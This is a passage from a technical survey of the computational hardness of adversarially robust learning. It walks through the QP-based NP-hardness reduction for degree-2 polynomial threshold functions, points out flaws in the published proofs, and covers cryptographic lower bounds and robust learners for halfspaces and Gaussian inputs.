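If this condition holds everywhere, then along the straight line from (x, r) to (x + u, 0), where ‖u‖ ≤ r, the change in x raises Q by at most as much as the decrease in a lowers it, so Q(x + u, 0) ≤ Q(x, r). The same argument starting from (x, −r) gives the lower bound Q(x + u, 0) ≥ Q(x, −r). The condition is convex in the coefficients of Q, so an optimizer can enforce it at any degree without maximizing a polynomial over a ball.

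However, the bounds may be loose. The algorithm also enforces the condition only on average over Gaussian inputs, then smooths the polynomial to correct for inputs where the condition fails. It therefore does not solve robust ERM for degree-3 PTFs on an arbitrary training set, where the classifier must give the correct label throughout every example's ball.

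## Building a training set on which the question is NP-hard

It is NP-hard to check whether a given degree-2 PTF is robust on one max-norm ball, but this does not by itself make it hard to fit a robust one, because the learner chooses its own classifier. If the training set is a single positive example at the origin, the constant classifier + is robust on it at every budget, and checking this does not require solving a QP instance. On a larger training set, a PTF that is easy to check might fit just as well as one that is hard to check.

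Awasthi and colleagues therefore build a training set on which only one degree-2 PTF can be robust. An instance of QP consists of a symmetric matrix A with zeros on its diagonal and a number β. Let p(x) = xᵀAx, and let M be the largest value of p over vectors of +1s and −1s. It is NP-hard to decide whether M is below or above β. They construct the labelled points from A and β so that this PTF is robust on all of them exactly when M is below β.

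Each point has the n coordinates of x and one more coordinate, z. The PTF is sgn(z − p(x)). Its boundary is the surface z = p(x), and its value is + above the surface and − below it.

### Pairs of examples around the surface

The construction works as follows:

1. Draw x at random, with each coordinate an independent Gaussian of standard deviation ρ, and set z = p(x). The point (x, z) then lies on the surface.
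2. Let s be the vector of signs of the gradient of p at x. A small step in the direction s raises p.
3. Add a positive example at (x − δs, z + δ) and a negative example at (x + δs, z − δ).
4. Repeat these steps until there are m pairs, where m is greater than (n + 1)².
5. Add one last positive example at (0, α), where α = δ²β + δ.

Suppose p(x) = 2x₁x₂, δ = 1, and the first surface point is (10, 5, 100). The gradient of p there is (10, 20), so s = (1, 1). The positive example is (9, 4, 101) and the negative example is (11, 6, 99). The classifier sgn(z − p(x)) labels both correctly, because 101 − 72 = 29 and 99 − 132 = −33.

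In the ball around the positive example, x₁ runs from 8 to 10, x₂ from 3 to 5 and z from 100 to 102. The smallest value of z − p(x) there is 100 − 2·10·5 = 0, at the corner (10, 5, 100). In the ball around the negative example, the largest value of z − p(x) is 0, at the same point. So each ball touches the boundary only at that point and otherwise lies on the correct side.

The two examples differ by 2δ in every coordinate, so their balls meet only at a corner. If they differed only in z, the balls would share a whole face, and a curved boundary could not pass between them.

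The surface points must be far enough from the origin. The proof requires, for every row i of A,

|Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ| > δ · Σⱼ |Aᵢⱼ|.

The left side is half the size of the gradient in coordinate i. When the inequality holds, the linear effect of any move within the two balls outweighs the quadratic effect. At (10, 5, 100), the left sides are 5 and 10, and both right sides are 1. The inequality fails at the surface point (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The positive example for that point would be (−0.5, −0.5, 1.5). Its ball has a corner at (−1.5, −1.5, 0.5), where p is 4.5 and the classifier outputs −.

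A Gaussian with a large standard deviation is rarely close to zero. If ρ is a large enough multiple of δn^(3/2)m, the inequality holds with high probability for all rows and all m surface points.

### Why the balls must be open

Let q(x, z) be any polynomial whose sign is robust on a pair. Then q is at least zero throughout the positive ball and below zero throughout the negative one. Since q is continuous, it equals zero at the surface point where the two balls touch.

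The reduction is correct with open balls, but not with the closed balls that Awasthi and colleagues use in their definition. No function is robust on two closed balls that touch and have opposite labels, so under that definition their training set never has a robust fit, whatever the value of M. The theorem for open balls still concerns a natural question, because a classifier is robust on the open ball of radius δ exactly when it is robust at every budget below δ.

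A version for closed balls would have to place the two examples slightly more than 2δ apart. The polynomial q would then be only approximately zero at the surface points, so the next step would have to work despite small errors. Awasthi and colleagues remark that it does, because a polynomial of Gaussian variables is rarely close to zero, but they do not give the details.

### Why only one polynomial is left

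A degree-2 polynomial q(x, z) has (n + 2)(n + 3)/2 coefficients. For a fixed surface point, the condition q(x, z) = 0 is one linear equation in these coefficients. The polynomial z − p(x) and all its multiples satisfy every such equation, and the proof has to show that no other degree-2 polynomial does.

With n = 2 there are ten monomials: 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂, x₂², x₁z, x₂z, z² and z. On the surface z = 2x₁x₂, the monomial z is twice x₁x₂. The other nine remain linearly independent, because x₁z, x₂z and z² become constant multiples of the new monomials x₁²x₂, x₁x₂² and x₁²x₂². Nine equations from random surface points therefore leave only the multiples of z − 2x₁x₂ as solutions. The construction requires more than (n + 1)² = 9 pairs, so ten pairs are enough, and the training set has 21 examples.

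The same argument works for any n, provided A is not zero. Suppose the equations still allow a polynomial q that is not a multiple of z − p(x). On the surface, q becomes a nonzero polynomial in x, and a random Gaussian x is a root of it with probability 0. The next surface point therefore rules out q, and the dimension of the solution space drops by one. After (n + 1)(n + 4)/2 points, only the multiples of z − p(x) are left. This number of points is at most (n + 1)² for n ≥ 2.

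So any degree-2 PTF that is robust on all the pairs has the form sgn(C(z − p(x))). C must be positive to match the pairs' labels, so the classifier is equivalent to sgn(z − p(x)).

### The last example

The last example, (0, α), makes the learner's success depend on the QP instance. In the ball around it, z is greater than α − δ = δ²β but can come arbitrarily close to that bound. Like the graph polynomial earlier, p is largest at a corner of the ball, where it equals δ²M. If M is below β, z − p(x) is positive throughout the ball. If M is above β, the adversary can move x towards the best corner and lower z until z − p(x) is negative.

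For p(x) = 2x₁x₂, M is 2. With β = 3 and δ = 1, the last example is (0, 0, 4). In its ball z is at least 3 and p is at most 2, so the classifier is robust there. With β = 1, the last example is (0, 0, 2), and the adversary can reach (0.9, 0.9, 1.1), where z − p(x) = 1.1 − 1.62 = −0.52, so the classifier gets that point wrong. The ten pairs rule out every other degree-2 PTF, so with β = 1 none is robust on the whole training set.

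An algorithm that could quickly decide whether some degree-2 PTF has zero robust training error would therefore also solve QP quickly. The theorem holds for every δ > 0 and assumes that NP ≠ RP, where RP is the class of problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve while erring only when the correct answer is yes. This is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, and the proof uses it because the surface points are random. The hardness comes from restricting the learner to PTFs, since the nearest-neighbour rule fits the same training set robustly.

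Awasthi and colleagues state the hardness for PTFs of degree 2 and higher but write out the proof only for degree 2. The construction extends to any fixed degree d, with more pairs to match the larger number of coefficients. A robust polynomial q must then vanish on the whole surface, so we can write it as (z − p)ᵏ·r, where r does not vanish on the whole surface. If k were even, r would have opposite signs on the two balls of each pair, so it would be zero at every surface point and hence on the whole surface. This contradicts the choice of r, so k is odd. If M is above β, the surface passes through the ball around the last example. Since q must be at least zero on both sides of the surface there, r would have to change sign at the surface and vanish there, which is again impossible.

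### Allowing a constant share of errors

On this training set, a learner allowed one mistake can make it on the last example and use sgn(z − p(x)) for any M. Awasthi and colleagues prevent this with a second training set that contains n³ copies of the last example and n³ pairs, for a total of 3n³ examples.

Suppose a degree-2 PTF makes robust mistakes on a fraction ε < ⅓ of these examples. It then makes fewer than n³ mistakes, so it is robust on at least one copy of the last example. Each mistake affects at most one pair, so the PTF is robust on both examples in at least n³ − 3εn³ pairs. For large n this is more than (n + 1)², and these pairs again force the PTF to be sgn(z − p(x)). This holds whichever pairs they are, because the argument about random points fails with probability 0 for every choice of pairs.

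With n = 10, there are 3,000 examples. An error of ¼ allows 750 mistakes, which leaves at least 250 intact pairs, more than the 122 required for the argument.

It is therefore NP-hard, in the same randomized sense, to distinguish training sets with a perfect robust fit from those on which every degree-2 PTF has a robust training error above ε. The main theorem states this for ε below ¼ and the appendix for ε below 2/7, but the argument works for any constant below ⅓. The bound cannot exceed ⅓ with this training set because only n³ of the 3n³ examples are negative, so the constant classifier + has a robust training error of exactly ⅓.

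### Deciding whether a fit exists, and finding one

Awasthi and colleagues present these results as showing that learning is hard even when a perfect robust fit exists. The reductions prove something narrower, because the pairs that force the polynomial also make it easy to find. The midpoint of each pair lies on the surface z = p(x), and solving the linear equations for these midpoints gives z − p(x) up to a constant factor. If any degree-2 PTF is robust on the training set, it is this one. A learner that can assume a robust fit exists can therefore output a perfect one without solving QP, but it cannot quickly tell whether the classifier is robust on the last example.

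The usual way to turn the hardness of fitting data into the hardness of learning is to run the learner on the uniform distribution over the N training examples with a target error of 1/(2N), which allows no mistakes. One then checks the learner's output against the training set and, if it makes a mistake, concludes that no perfect fit exists. This check is easy for ordinary error, but it is NP-hard for the robust error of a degree-2 PTF under the max norm, so the argument fails in that case.

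The reductions rule out any fast algorithm that either returns a robust PTF or correctly reports failure, as Awasthi and colleagues say in a remark. The ellipsoid method for degree-2 PTFs gives answers of this kind, but with a smaller budget. However, γ-approximate robust learning, as they define it, requires nothing of the learner when no perfect fit exists, so the reductions leave open whether a fast proper learner could achieve it with γ = 1.

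### How much robustness a fast algorithm must give up

The exact reduction applies only at the full budget. At a smaller budget, the balls of a pair no longer touch, so a robust polynomial need not vanish at the surface points. To show that the problem remains hard at a smaller budget, Awasthi and colleagues start from a gap version of QP. The task is to tell instances with M < s from those with M > ηs, where η > 1 is a factor for which this is still hard.

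From such an instance they build a second kind of training set. Their proof aims to show that some degree-2 PTF is robust at δ in the first case, while none is robust even at Cδ/√η in the second, for some constant C. An algorithm that returns a PTF robust at δ/γ, or correctly reports that none is robust at δ, would then need γ to be at least of order √η. (Their theorem for distributions puts the factor √η on the wrong side, so that the second budget can be larger than δ. The proof concerns a smaller one.)

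The intended classifier is now sgn(xᵀAx − z), which labels points below the surface z = xᵀAx positive, and δ = 1/s. Robustness depends on the negative example at (0, 2δ). At budget δ, the quadratic form reaches δ²M, which is below δ²s = δ in the first case, while z is at least δ, so the classifier is robust at this example. At budget δ/γ, the form reaches δ²M/γ², which exceeds δη/γ² in the second case, while z can fall below 2δ. The classifier therefore fails whenever γ² ≤ η/2, or equivalently γ ≤ √(η/2), which is where the square root comes from.

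The proof must also handle all other degree-2 polynomials. After scaling so that the coefficient of z is −1, such a polynomial consists of a quadratic form xᵀA′x, the term −z, and terms in xᵢ, z², xᵢz and a constant. Five groups of examples constrain the coefficients. In the table, v = 1/√(2(ε + |Aᵢⱼ|)) for a small ε, so that the form is close to +1 or −1 when two coordinates have size v and the rest are zero. K, τ and τ′ are large numbers.

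| Group | Position of x | Values of z and labels | What correct labels bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Origin | 2δ, 1 and τ′ with −; −2δ, −1 and −τ′ with + | Constant term, coefficient of z² |
| 2 | ±τ in one coordinate | K with −; −K with + | Coefficients of xᵢ² and xᵢz |
| 3 | ±v in two coordinates | 2 with − | Size of A′ᵢⱼ from above |
| 4 | ±2v in two coordinates | 1 with the sign of Aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ | Size of A′ᵢⱼ from below, and its sign |
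| 5 | ±v in two coordinates | −2 with + | Linear terms, together with group 3 |

Group 3 shows that |A′ᵢⱼ| is less than about 2|Aᵢⱼ|. Group 4, which makes sense only where Aᵢⱼ is not zero, has coordinates twice as large, so the form is four times as large. Its absolute value must exceed 1 where Aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ is positive, so A′ᵢⱼ has the same sign as Aᵢⱼ and more than about a quarter of its size. The proof then uses robustness at (0, 2δ) to derive that xᵀA′x is below 20δ on the ball of radius δ/γ, and so below 20γ²δ on the ball of radius δ. The next line states that xᵀAx is below 50γ²δ on the same ball, which contradicts M > ηs when η is at least 50γ².

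### The step from A′ to A

That last step does not follow. At a form's best vector, large positive and negative terms may almost cancel, and changing the entries by different constant factors can destroy the cancellation.

For example, let A′ have −1 everywhere off the diagonal. Then xᵀA′x = n − (x₁ + … + xₙ)², so its maximum over sign vectors is n for even n. Now split the coordinates into two equal halves, and let A have −1 within each half and −2 between the halves. Each entry of A′ is either equal to the corresponding entry of A or half of it, which is well within the bounds that the five groups establish. But the maximum of xᵀAx is n²/2 + n, reached when x is +1 on one half and −1 on the other. For n = 100, the two maxima are 100 and 5,100.

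Dutta's 2020 thesis includes the same reduction, after a simpler version in which the learner may only use classifiers of the form sgn(xᵀA′x − z). The thesis also has a bound on the linear terms, which is missing from the paper. But Dutta asserts without proof that the maxima of the two forms agree up to a constant factor, and repeats the paper's step in the main version.

The example above is a counterexample to the simpler version. Multiplying both matrices by 11 makes their non-zero entries exceed 10 in size, as required. With s = 12n and n = 100, A belongs to the second case for any η up to 46, so no classifier of the permitted form should be robust, even at a much smaller budget. But sgn(xᵀA′x − z) is robust at the full budget δ on every training example in the simpler version.

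This step looks fixable. If two coordinates of x have size T, the term in Aᵢⱼ grows like T², while the effect of a perturbation grows only like T. Extra examples far from the origin could therefore keep each A′ᵢⱼ within a tiny fraction of Aᵢⱼ. The two maxima would then differ by at most the sum of these small errors.

A second problem, at the positive example (0, −2δ) in group 1, is harder to fix. In the ball around this example, z can rise to −δ, so the intended classifier is robust there only if xᵀAx stays above −δ. This means the minimum of xᵀAx over sign vectors must be at least −s, but the first case limits only the maximum. For example, the matrix with −1 everywhere off the diagonal has a maximum of n and a minimum of −(n² − n). With this matrix and s just above n, the intended classifier fails at (0, −2δ) although the instance belongs to the first case.

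Without the example, the learner could choose a very negative constant term, which would make the classifier robust at (0, 2δ) whatever the form is. Dutta's simpler version avoids this problem only because its classifiers have no constant term.

Using only QP instances whose minimum is above −s does not help either, because the gap problem is then easy for large η. The largest value of xᵀAy over two separate sign vectors x and y is at least M and at most M plus the absolute value of the minimum. It is therefore below 2s in the first case and above ηs in the second. By Grothendieck's inequality, a semidefinite program can compute this value to within a factor of about 1.79, so it can distinguish the two cases once η exceeds about 3.6.

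The claimed bound also needs a stronger assumption than the theorem's NP ≠ RP. Before *On non-approximability for quadratic programs* (Arora, Berger and colleagues, 2005), QP was known to be NP-hard to approximate only within factors below 13/11, or about 1.18. With the constants in the reduction, the bound rules out nothing unless η exceeds 50. Arora and colleagues extended the hardness to a factor that grows like logᶜ n, for some constant c > 0, but they proved only quasi-NP-hardness, which means that a fast algorithm would solve every problem in NP in quasi-polynomial time, such as n^(log n). The theorem would then rule out values of γ below order (log n)^(c/2), compared with the O(√log n) that the known algorithm achieves.

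Without a repair, the proofs do not establish that deciding robust realizability by degree-2 PTFs remains hard when the algorithm may lose a growing factor of the budget. The exact reduction does not depend on either faulty step, because its pairs fully determine the polynomial and its last example tests only the maximum. The hardness of QP still limits how well a fast algorithm can attack a given degree-2 PTF. An algorithm that searches for a robust PTF by repeatedly attacking candidates is subject to this limit, but another kind of algorithm might not be.

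## Whether richer hypotheses or well-behaved data remove the hardness

The exact QP reduction shows that it is hard to decide whether any degree-2 PTF robustly fits the reduction's training set. If the balls are open, however, the nearest-neighbour rule robustly fits that set whether M is above or below β. The classifier sgn(z − p(x)) is robust on every pair for any value of M, so no positive ball from one pair overlaps a negative ball from another. The last example, (0, α), is also far enough from the negative examples. The coordinates of the surface points are Gaussians with a standard deviation far above δ, so with high probability the first coordinate of every surface point is more than 3δ from zero. A negative example differs from its surface point by δ in that coordinate, so it is more than 2δ from (0, α). The separation of the training set is therefore exactly 2δ, which gives the nearest-neighbour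 rule zero robust training error.

The hardness thus comes from requiring the learner to output a polynomial threshold function (PTF). For balls in a norm, the nearest-neighbour rule is robust on the training set whenever some function is, so any remaining hardness for improper learners, which may output other kinds of function, must be in achieving low robust error on new examples. Cryptography provides tasks on which that error is provably hard to reduce.

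### Labels that only a key can recover

A pseudorandom generator is a fast procedure that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer string that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses one to define two classes. One class consists of random n-bit strings, and the other of the generator's outputs on random seeds of n/2 bits.

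A robust classifier exists because the generator's outputs are rare, making up at most 2^(n/2) of the 2ⁿ strings. With n = 1,000, fewer than 2⁴⁶⁹ strings lie within 100 flips of any given output, so a random string is that close to some output with probability below 2^(500 + 469 − 1000) = 2⁻³¹. A classifier that assigns a string to the generator's class only when it is within 50 flips of an output is therefore almost perfectly robust to an adversary who can flip 50 bits. But no fast classifier can do noticeably better than guessing, even on unperturbed strings, because such a classifier would distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings, which the generator's pseudorandomness rules out.

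Bubeck and colleagues switch to the Blum–Blum–Shub generator so that someone with a secret key can classify inputs quickly. The key is a pair of large primes p and q with product N. The generator turns the seed into a number that is a square modulo N, then repeatedly takes square roots modulo N and outputs a bit for whether each root is odd or even. Each input in the generator's class is a seed followed by these bits. Anyone who knows p and q can recompute the bits from the seed and compare them with those in the input. The bits look random to anyone else if the quadratic residuosity assumption holds, meaning that no fast algorithm can tell squares modulo N from certain non-squares without knowing the factors.

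Few examples are enough to identify a good classifier because the key is short. Suppose the key has 128 bits and each of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys gives one candidate classifier. The probability that a candidate with robust error above 1 percent makes no robust mistake on m random examples is at most 0.99ᵐ. With 9,300 examples, the probability that at least one such candidate makes no robust mistake is below 1 percent. Robust ERM over the candidates would therefore find a good classifier, but trying 2¹²⁸ keys is not feasible. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, prove a general version in which the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. They also extend it to many infinite families by covering them with a finite set of candidates.

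So far the task is hard even without an adversary. To make ordinary learning easy, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues add a coordinate that reveals the label. An ordinary classifier can read this coordinate, but the adversary can overwrite it, so a robust learner still faces the original problem.

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues describe the classifier that knows p and q as fast and robust to large perturbations. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, object that it is fast only against a constant number of flipped bits. If the adversary corrupts the seed, the classifier can no longer recompute the other bits from it and has to try every way of undoing the flips. For a string of 1,000 bits and five flips, that is more than 8 × 10¹² possibilities. Whether knowing p and q allows a faster correction appears to be an open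 problem in computational number theory.

### Adding an error-correcting code

Degwekar and colleagues fix this with an error-correcting code, which turns a message into a longer string from which a fast decoder can recover the message after some of the bits have changed. They combine the code with a pseudorandom function F_k, which maps a string x to one bit. For anyone without the secret key k, its values are indistinguishable from coin tosses. The two classes are

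class 0: the bit 0, followed by Encode(x, F_k(x)),

class 1: the bit 1, followed by Encode(x, 1 − F_k(x)),

where x is random and the encoded part has L bits. The decoder corrects up to L/8 flips.

A classifier with the key ignores the first bit, decodes the rest to a pair (x, c) and checks whether c equals F_k(x). This classifier is fast and robust to L/8 bit flips. A learner without the key can read the first bit, but the adversary sets it to 0 on every input. The learner must then predict F_k(x) for a string x it has almost certainly never seen, and no fast algorithm can do this noticeably better than chance. The result assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, which is the minimal assumption of cryptography.

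The nearest-neighbour rule has zero robust training error on every training set from this task, because each codeword belongs to only one class and any two codewords differ in more than L/4 bits. They must differ that much for the decoder to correct L/8 flips. But on new examples the rule does no better than chance once the adversary overwrites the first bit. A classifier with the right key also has zero robust training error, and it keeps its accuracy on new data.

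The adversary contributes little to this hardness, because without the first bit the labels would be just as unpredictable on unperturbed inputs. Degwekar and colleagues therefore give a second construction, in which a learner can find out everything about the unperturbed data and still fail under perturbation.

The inputs have 8n bits. One class consists of the codewords of a linear code, which are the strings that satisfy 2n parity checks. Each check requires a particular set of positions to contain an even number of ones. The other class consists of the same codewords with every bit flipped. From enough examples, a learner can recover the code by Gaussian elimination, so it can separate the classes and generate new examples. The adversary then flips a small number t of random bits. Under the Learning Parity with Noise assumption, no fast algorithm can distinguish noisy codewords of a random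 linear code from random strings, so a fast learner can no longer separate the classes.

The code looks random, but whoever constructs it also keeps a secret list of n sparse checks. Each check involves exactly t positions, where t is odd, and each position appears in at most t checks. On an unperturbed codeword all n checks are even. When every bit is flipped they are all odd, because each involves an odd number of positions. With n = 3,600, the inputs have 28,800 bits and t is 19. An adversary who flips 60 bits can change at most 60 · 19 = 1,140 of the 3,600 checks, so the majority of the checks still reveals the class. (The paper instead sets the cut-off at n odd checks, a number that n checks can never exceed. A cut-off of n/2 works.)

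This classifier tolerates about √n flips, a share of the input that shrinks toward zero as n grows, while a classifier with unlimited time could tolerate a constant share. Under a stronger assumption about noisy codewords, Degwekar and colleagues prove that no fast classifier is robust to a constant share of flips, even for someone with a secret.

### Hardness from any class that is hard to learn

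Gourdeau and colleagues show that robust learning on bit strings can be hard if some class of functions is hard to learn in the ordinary sense. This is a weaker assumption than the existence of one-way functions, which implies it but is not believed to follow from it.

A repetition code shows how such an argument works. Let c be an unknown function from a class that is hard to learn. Each x is turned into a new input by writing every bit of x three times and adding c(x) at the end. For example, if x is the two-bit string 10 and c(x) = 1, the new input is 1110001. An ordinary classifier can read c(x) from the last bit. If the adversary can flip one bit, a robust classifier can take a majority vote within each group of three to recover x, then apply c.

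Suppose a fast algorithm could learn a robust classifier h for these inputs. Given ordinary examples of c, we could build the longer inputs ourselves and run the algorithm on them. To predict c at a new x, we would write each bit three times, add a 0 and apply h. This string is at most one flip from the correct input for x, so h outputs c(x) unless it makes a robust mistake on that input. This would be a fast way to learn c, contrary to the assumption. The true label, c applied to the majority votes, doesn't change within the ball, so the two definitions of a robust mistake agree here.

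Gourdeau and colleagues point out that their reduction also works when the learner can request the labels of inputs it chooses, provided that the original class is hard to learn with such queries.

### How artificial the hard data are

These tasks all use strings of bits or whole numbers, but the main hardness result of Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn concerns real-valued inputs. Each class looks like a standard Gaussian except in a hidden subspace, where the two classes follow well-separated distributions that match many of a Gaussian's moments. A linear classifier separates the unperturbed data. They prove that any statistical-query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn this task robustly. Such an algorithm never sees individual examples and can only query averages over the data, which it receives with a small error. Logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent can both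 work this way. The nearest-neighbour rule cannot, so the theorem does not cover it, although they expect it to need exponentially many examples.

The hardness results suggest that adversarial examples may be an unavoidable by-product of computational limits. But their data were constructed to make robust learning hard. In the tasks with a label bit, one fragile coordinate reveals the label, and the robust information is effectively encrypted.

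Degwekar and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from a converse theorem. If a robust classifier exists for a task but is hard to learn in their sense, they can use the task to build a one-way function. The robust classifier separates the two perturbed classes, so the classes must differ substantially, yet no fast algorithm can tell them apart. A pair of distributions like this is known to yield one-way functions. Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if classifying natural images led to new cryptography, so they suggest that fast robust learners for natural tasks exist and nobody has found them yet.

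Their theorem, however, applies only when a single fast adversary, such as one that always overwrites the first bit, defeats every efficiently learned classifier. Attacks on real classifiers usually adapt to the classifier, and Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether hardness against adaptive adversaries also implies cryptography. The theorem also requires tasks that are hard on average. Gourdeau and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that every fast learner fails on some function and distribution.

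### Distributions that limit the adversary

Assumptions about the data can make robust learning feasible. Gourdeau and colleagues show this for monotone conjunctions, which output 1 only if all of k chosen bits are 1. They use the exact-in-the-ball definition, under which only trivial classes can be robustly learned without assumptions about the distribution, even with unlimited computing time. Under the uniform distribution on n bits, however, monotone conjunctions are robustly learnable from polynomially many examples if the adversary can flip O(log n) bits, but not if the number of bits it can flip grows faster than log n.

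This threshold arises because a long conjunction rarely outputs 1. A conjunction of k bits outputs 1 with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so if k is much larger than log n, a training set of polynomial size usually contains only zeros and does not reveal which bits matter. A typical input has about k/2 of the chosen bits set to 0, and an adversary who can flip that many bits can make the conjunction output 1. With a budget of O(log n) flips, the adversary can do this only for short conjunctions, which output 1 often enough for the learner to identify them.

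For real-valued inputs, the relevant quantity is the boundary volume of a classifier f, the probability that a random input lies within distance r of a point to which f gives a different label:

Bdry_r(f) = Pr[ f(x + u) ≠ f(x) for some u with ‖u‖ ≤ r ].

The expected robust loss is at most the ordinary error plus the boundary volume, because a robust mistake at x requires the classifier either to mislabel x or to change its label within Euclidean distance r of x. For a halfspace under the standard Gaussian distribution, the boundary volume is at most about 0.8r, because the points within r of the boundary form a band of width 2r, and the signed distance from the boundary is a one-dimensional Gaussian whose density never exceeds 0.4.

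A small boundary volume does not guarantee zero robust training error. Suppose a halfspace through the origin labels 1,000 Gaussian inputs, and let r = 0.01. On average, eight of the inputs lie within r of its boundary, and the probability that none does is about 0.03 percent, so even the true classifier usually has positive robust training error. On the distribution as a whole, no classifier that gives both labels with positive probability has zero boundary volume, because Gaussian inputs leave no gap for a boundary. Results in this setting instead bound the ordinary error and the boundary volume, both averaged over the distribution.

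The standard improper method for learning halfspaces under such distributions is polynomial regression. It finds the polynomial p of bounded degree with the smallest average |p(x) − y|, then classifies by whether p(x) exceeds a threshold. For halfspaces, a degree of about 1/ε² gets within ε of the lowest possible error. But the resulting PTF can have a large boundary volume. The earlier example, the sign of x₁x₂⋯x₁₀₀, has degree 100, which is about the degree used for ε = 0.1. Its boundary volume at r = 0.01 is about 55 percent, compared with at most 0.8 percent for a halfspace.

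### Robust learning of halfspaces

A proper learner would avoid this problem because every halfspace has a small boundary volume. But as of Lange and Vasilyan's 2025 paper, the fastest known proper agnostic algorithm for Gaussian inputs took time n^O(1/ε⁴), where n is the number of coordinates. Polynomial regression takes n^Õ(1/ε²), where Õ hides logarithmic factors. Lange and Vasilyan give an improper learner that runs as fast as polynomial regression and outputs a robust classifier. That classifier has ordinary error at most opt + O(ε), where opt is the smallest error of any halfspace, and boundary volume O(r + ε).

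The guarantee holds for isotropic log-concave distributions with thin, Gaussian-like tails. Isotropic means the inputs have mean zero and the same variance in every direction, and log-concave means the logarithm of the density is concave. Examples include the standard Gaussian and the uniform distribution on a suitably scaled cube.

Their algorithm replaces the adversary with random noise, whose effect is much easier to measure:

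1. Run polynomial regression with two added constraints. Random noise of size comparable to r must rarely change the output, and few inputs may be isolated, meaning that noise changes their output with high probability.
2. Turn the polynomial into a classifier with four different thresholds, since no single one may keep the error and both noise measures low. Each threshold applies to one range of positions along a random direction, so the space has only a few seams between the regions.
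3. Correct the classifier point by point. For each input, estimate how often random noise changes the label, and flip the label if this happens too often.

The last step removes small regions with the wrong label, which an adversary can reach but random noise rarely hits. If noise rarely changes the label of x, any point within r of x with the opposite label must be isolated, so this step flips its label and every point within r of x gets the same label.

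The same noise estimates let a user check the result. Assuming that randomness does not make polynomial-time algorithms more powerful, Lange and Vasilyan give a fast deterministic verifier that takes a classifier and an input x. It always rejects if the label changes within r of x, and for classifiers from their algorithm it accepts all but an O(r + ε) share of inputs.

The correction step does not work for much broader classes. For example, a function might output 1 only between two parallel hyperplanes r/100 apart. Noise of size r almost always moves a point out of this band, so every point in it is isolated and the correction would erase the whole band. If r is much larger than ε, the corrected function is too inaccurate.

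### All functions with a bounded boundary profile

Lange and colleagues extend robust learning to every function whose boundary volume is at most Kr for all r, under standard Gaussian inputs. K, which they call the boundary profile, is a constant for Euclidean balls, of order √(log m) for intersections of m halfspaces, and at most of order n^(1/4) for convex sets. Their algorithm outputs a classifier with boundary volume O(Kr) and ordinary error at most ε above the lowest error in the class.

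The algorithm again fits a polynomial p to labels of 0 and 1 and then applies a threshold. Suppose p takes values between 0 and 1 and we draw the threshold uniformly from that range. The probability of mislabelling an example (x, y) is then |p(x) − y|. The probability that the label changes somewhere in the ball around x is the difference between the largest and smallest values of p on the ball. If both quantities are small on average, the expected error and boundary volume are small too.

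Computing this difference is NP-hard in general. Lange and colleagues replace it with the upper bound Q(x, r) − Q(x, −r), which comes from the extra coordinate a and the gradient constraint described earlier. The algorithm therefore solves a convex program:

minimize the average of |Q(x, 0) − y|

subject to: the average of Q(x, r) − Q(x, −r) is O(Kr), and ‖∇ₓQ‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

A fixed limit on the slope of p would also bound its variation on the ball, but the fit would be inaccurate because p has to rise steeply from 0 to 1 at the boundary. The gradient constraint allows Q to be steep in x wherever it is equally steep in a. The steepness in a widens the gap between Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r) only for inputs near the boundary, and the program limits only the average gap.

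To show that the program has a good solution, Lange and colleagues take a function f in the class and move its boundary outward by a distance a, or inward if a is negative. For the halfspace that outputs 1 when x₁ ≥ 0, the new function outputs 1 when x₁ + a ≥ 0. Averaging this function over Gaussian noise gives a smooth function of x₁ + a, which has the same slope in x₁ as in a and so satisfies the gradient constraint with equality. Before smoothing, the average difference between the values at a = r and a = −r equals the boundary volume of f, which is at most Kr.

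A low-degree polynomial can then approximate the smoothed function. Noise with standard deviation σ adds an error of about Kσ, so σ can be about ε/K. The polynomial then needs a degree of order 1/σ² + r²/σ⁴, up to logarithmic factors. It satisfies the gradient constraint only approximately, which is why the program has to allow small violations. Substituting ε/K for σ gives a running time of

n^Õ(K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴),

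because a polynomial in n variables has roughly n^k coefficients at degree k. The final classifier combines three thresholds, each used in its own region of the space. The paper credits OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol with proposing the extra-coordinate method.

When Kr is at most of order ε, the running time is n^Õ(K²/ε²). Up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, this matches a lower bound for statistical-query algorithms that only have to be accurate, so requiring robustness adds little to the difficulty. Both tasks still require a great deal of computation. With K = 1, ε = 0.1 and n = 784, and ignoring constants and logarithms, n^(K²/ε²) is about 10²⁸⁹.

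This result requires the Gaussian assumption. Lange and colleagues note that if the inputs can instead be codewords of an error-correcting code, every labelling of them is robust because they are far apart. A learner may then need exponentially many examples, since the labels it has seen give no information about the rest. The theorem also does not cover the hidden-subspace task of Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, because that task's inputs match many moments of a Gaussian but leave a gap between the classes that true Gaussian inputs would fill.

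## Neural networks: how much capacity zero robust training error takes

Lange and colleagues' learners output thresholded polynomials, but most image classifiers are neural networks. Whether a network can fit a training set robustly depends largely on the network's size.

A ReLU network passes its input through layers of units. Each hidden unit computes max(0, w·x + b), where x is the vector of the previous layer's outputs. The last layer outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. The width is the largest number of units in a hidden layer, the depth is the number of layers, and the parameters are all the weights and constants.

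Two hidden units are enough for the three points in the plane. The network

max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁) − 1

equals |x₁| − 1, which has the same sign as the strip classifier's polynomial x₁² − 1. It therefore has zero robust training error at every budget below 1.

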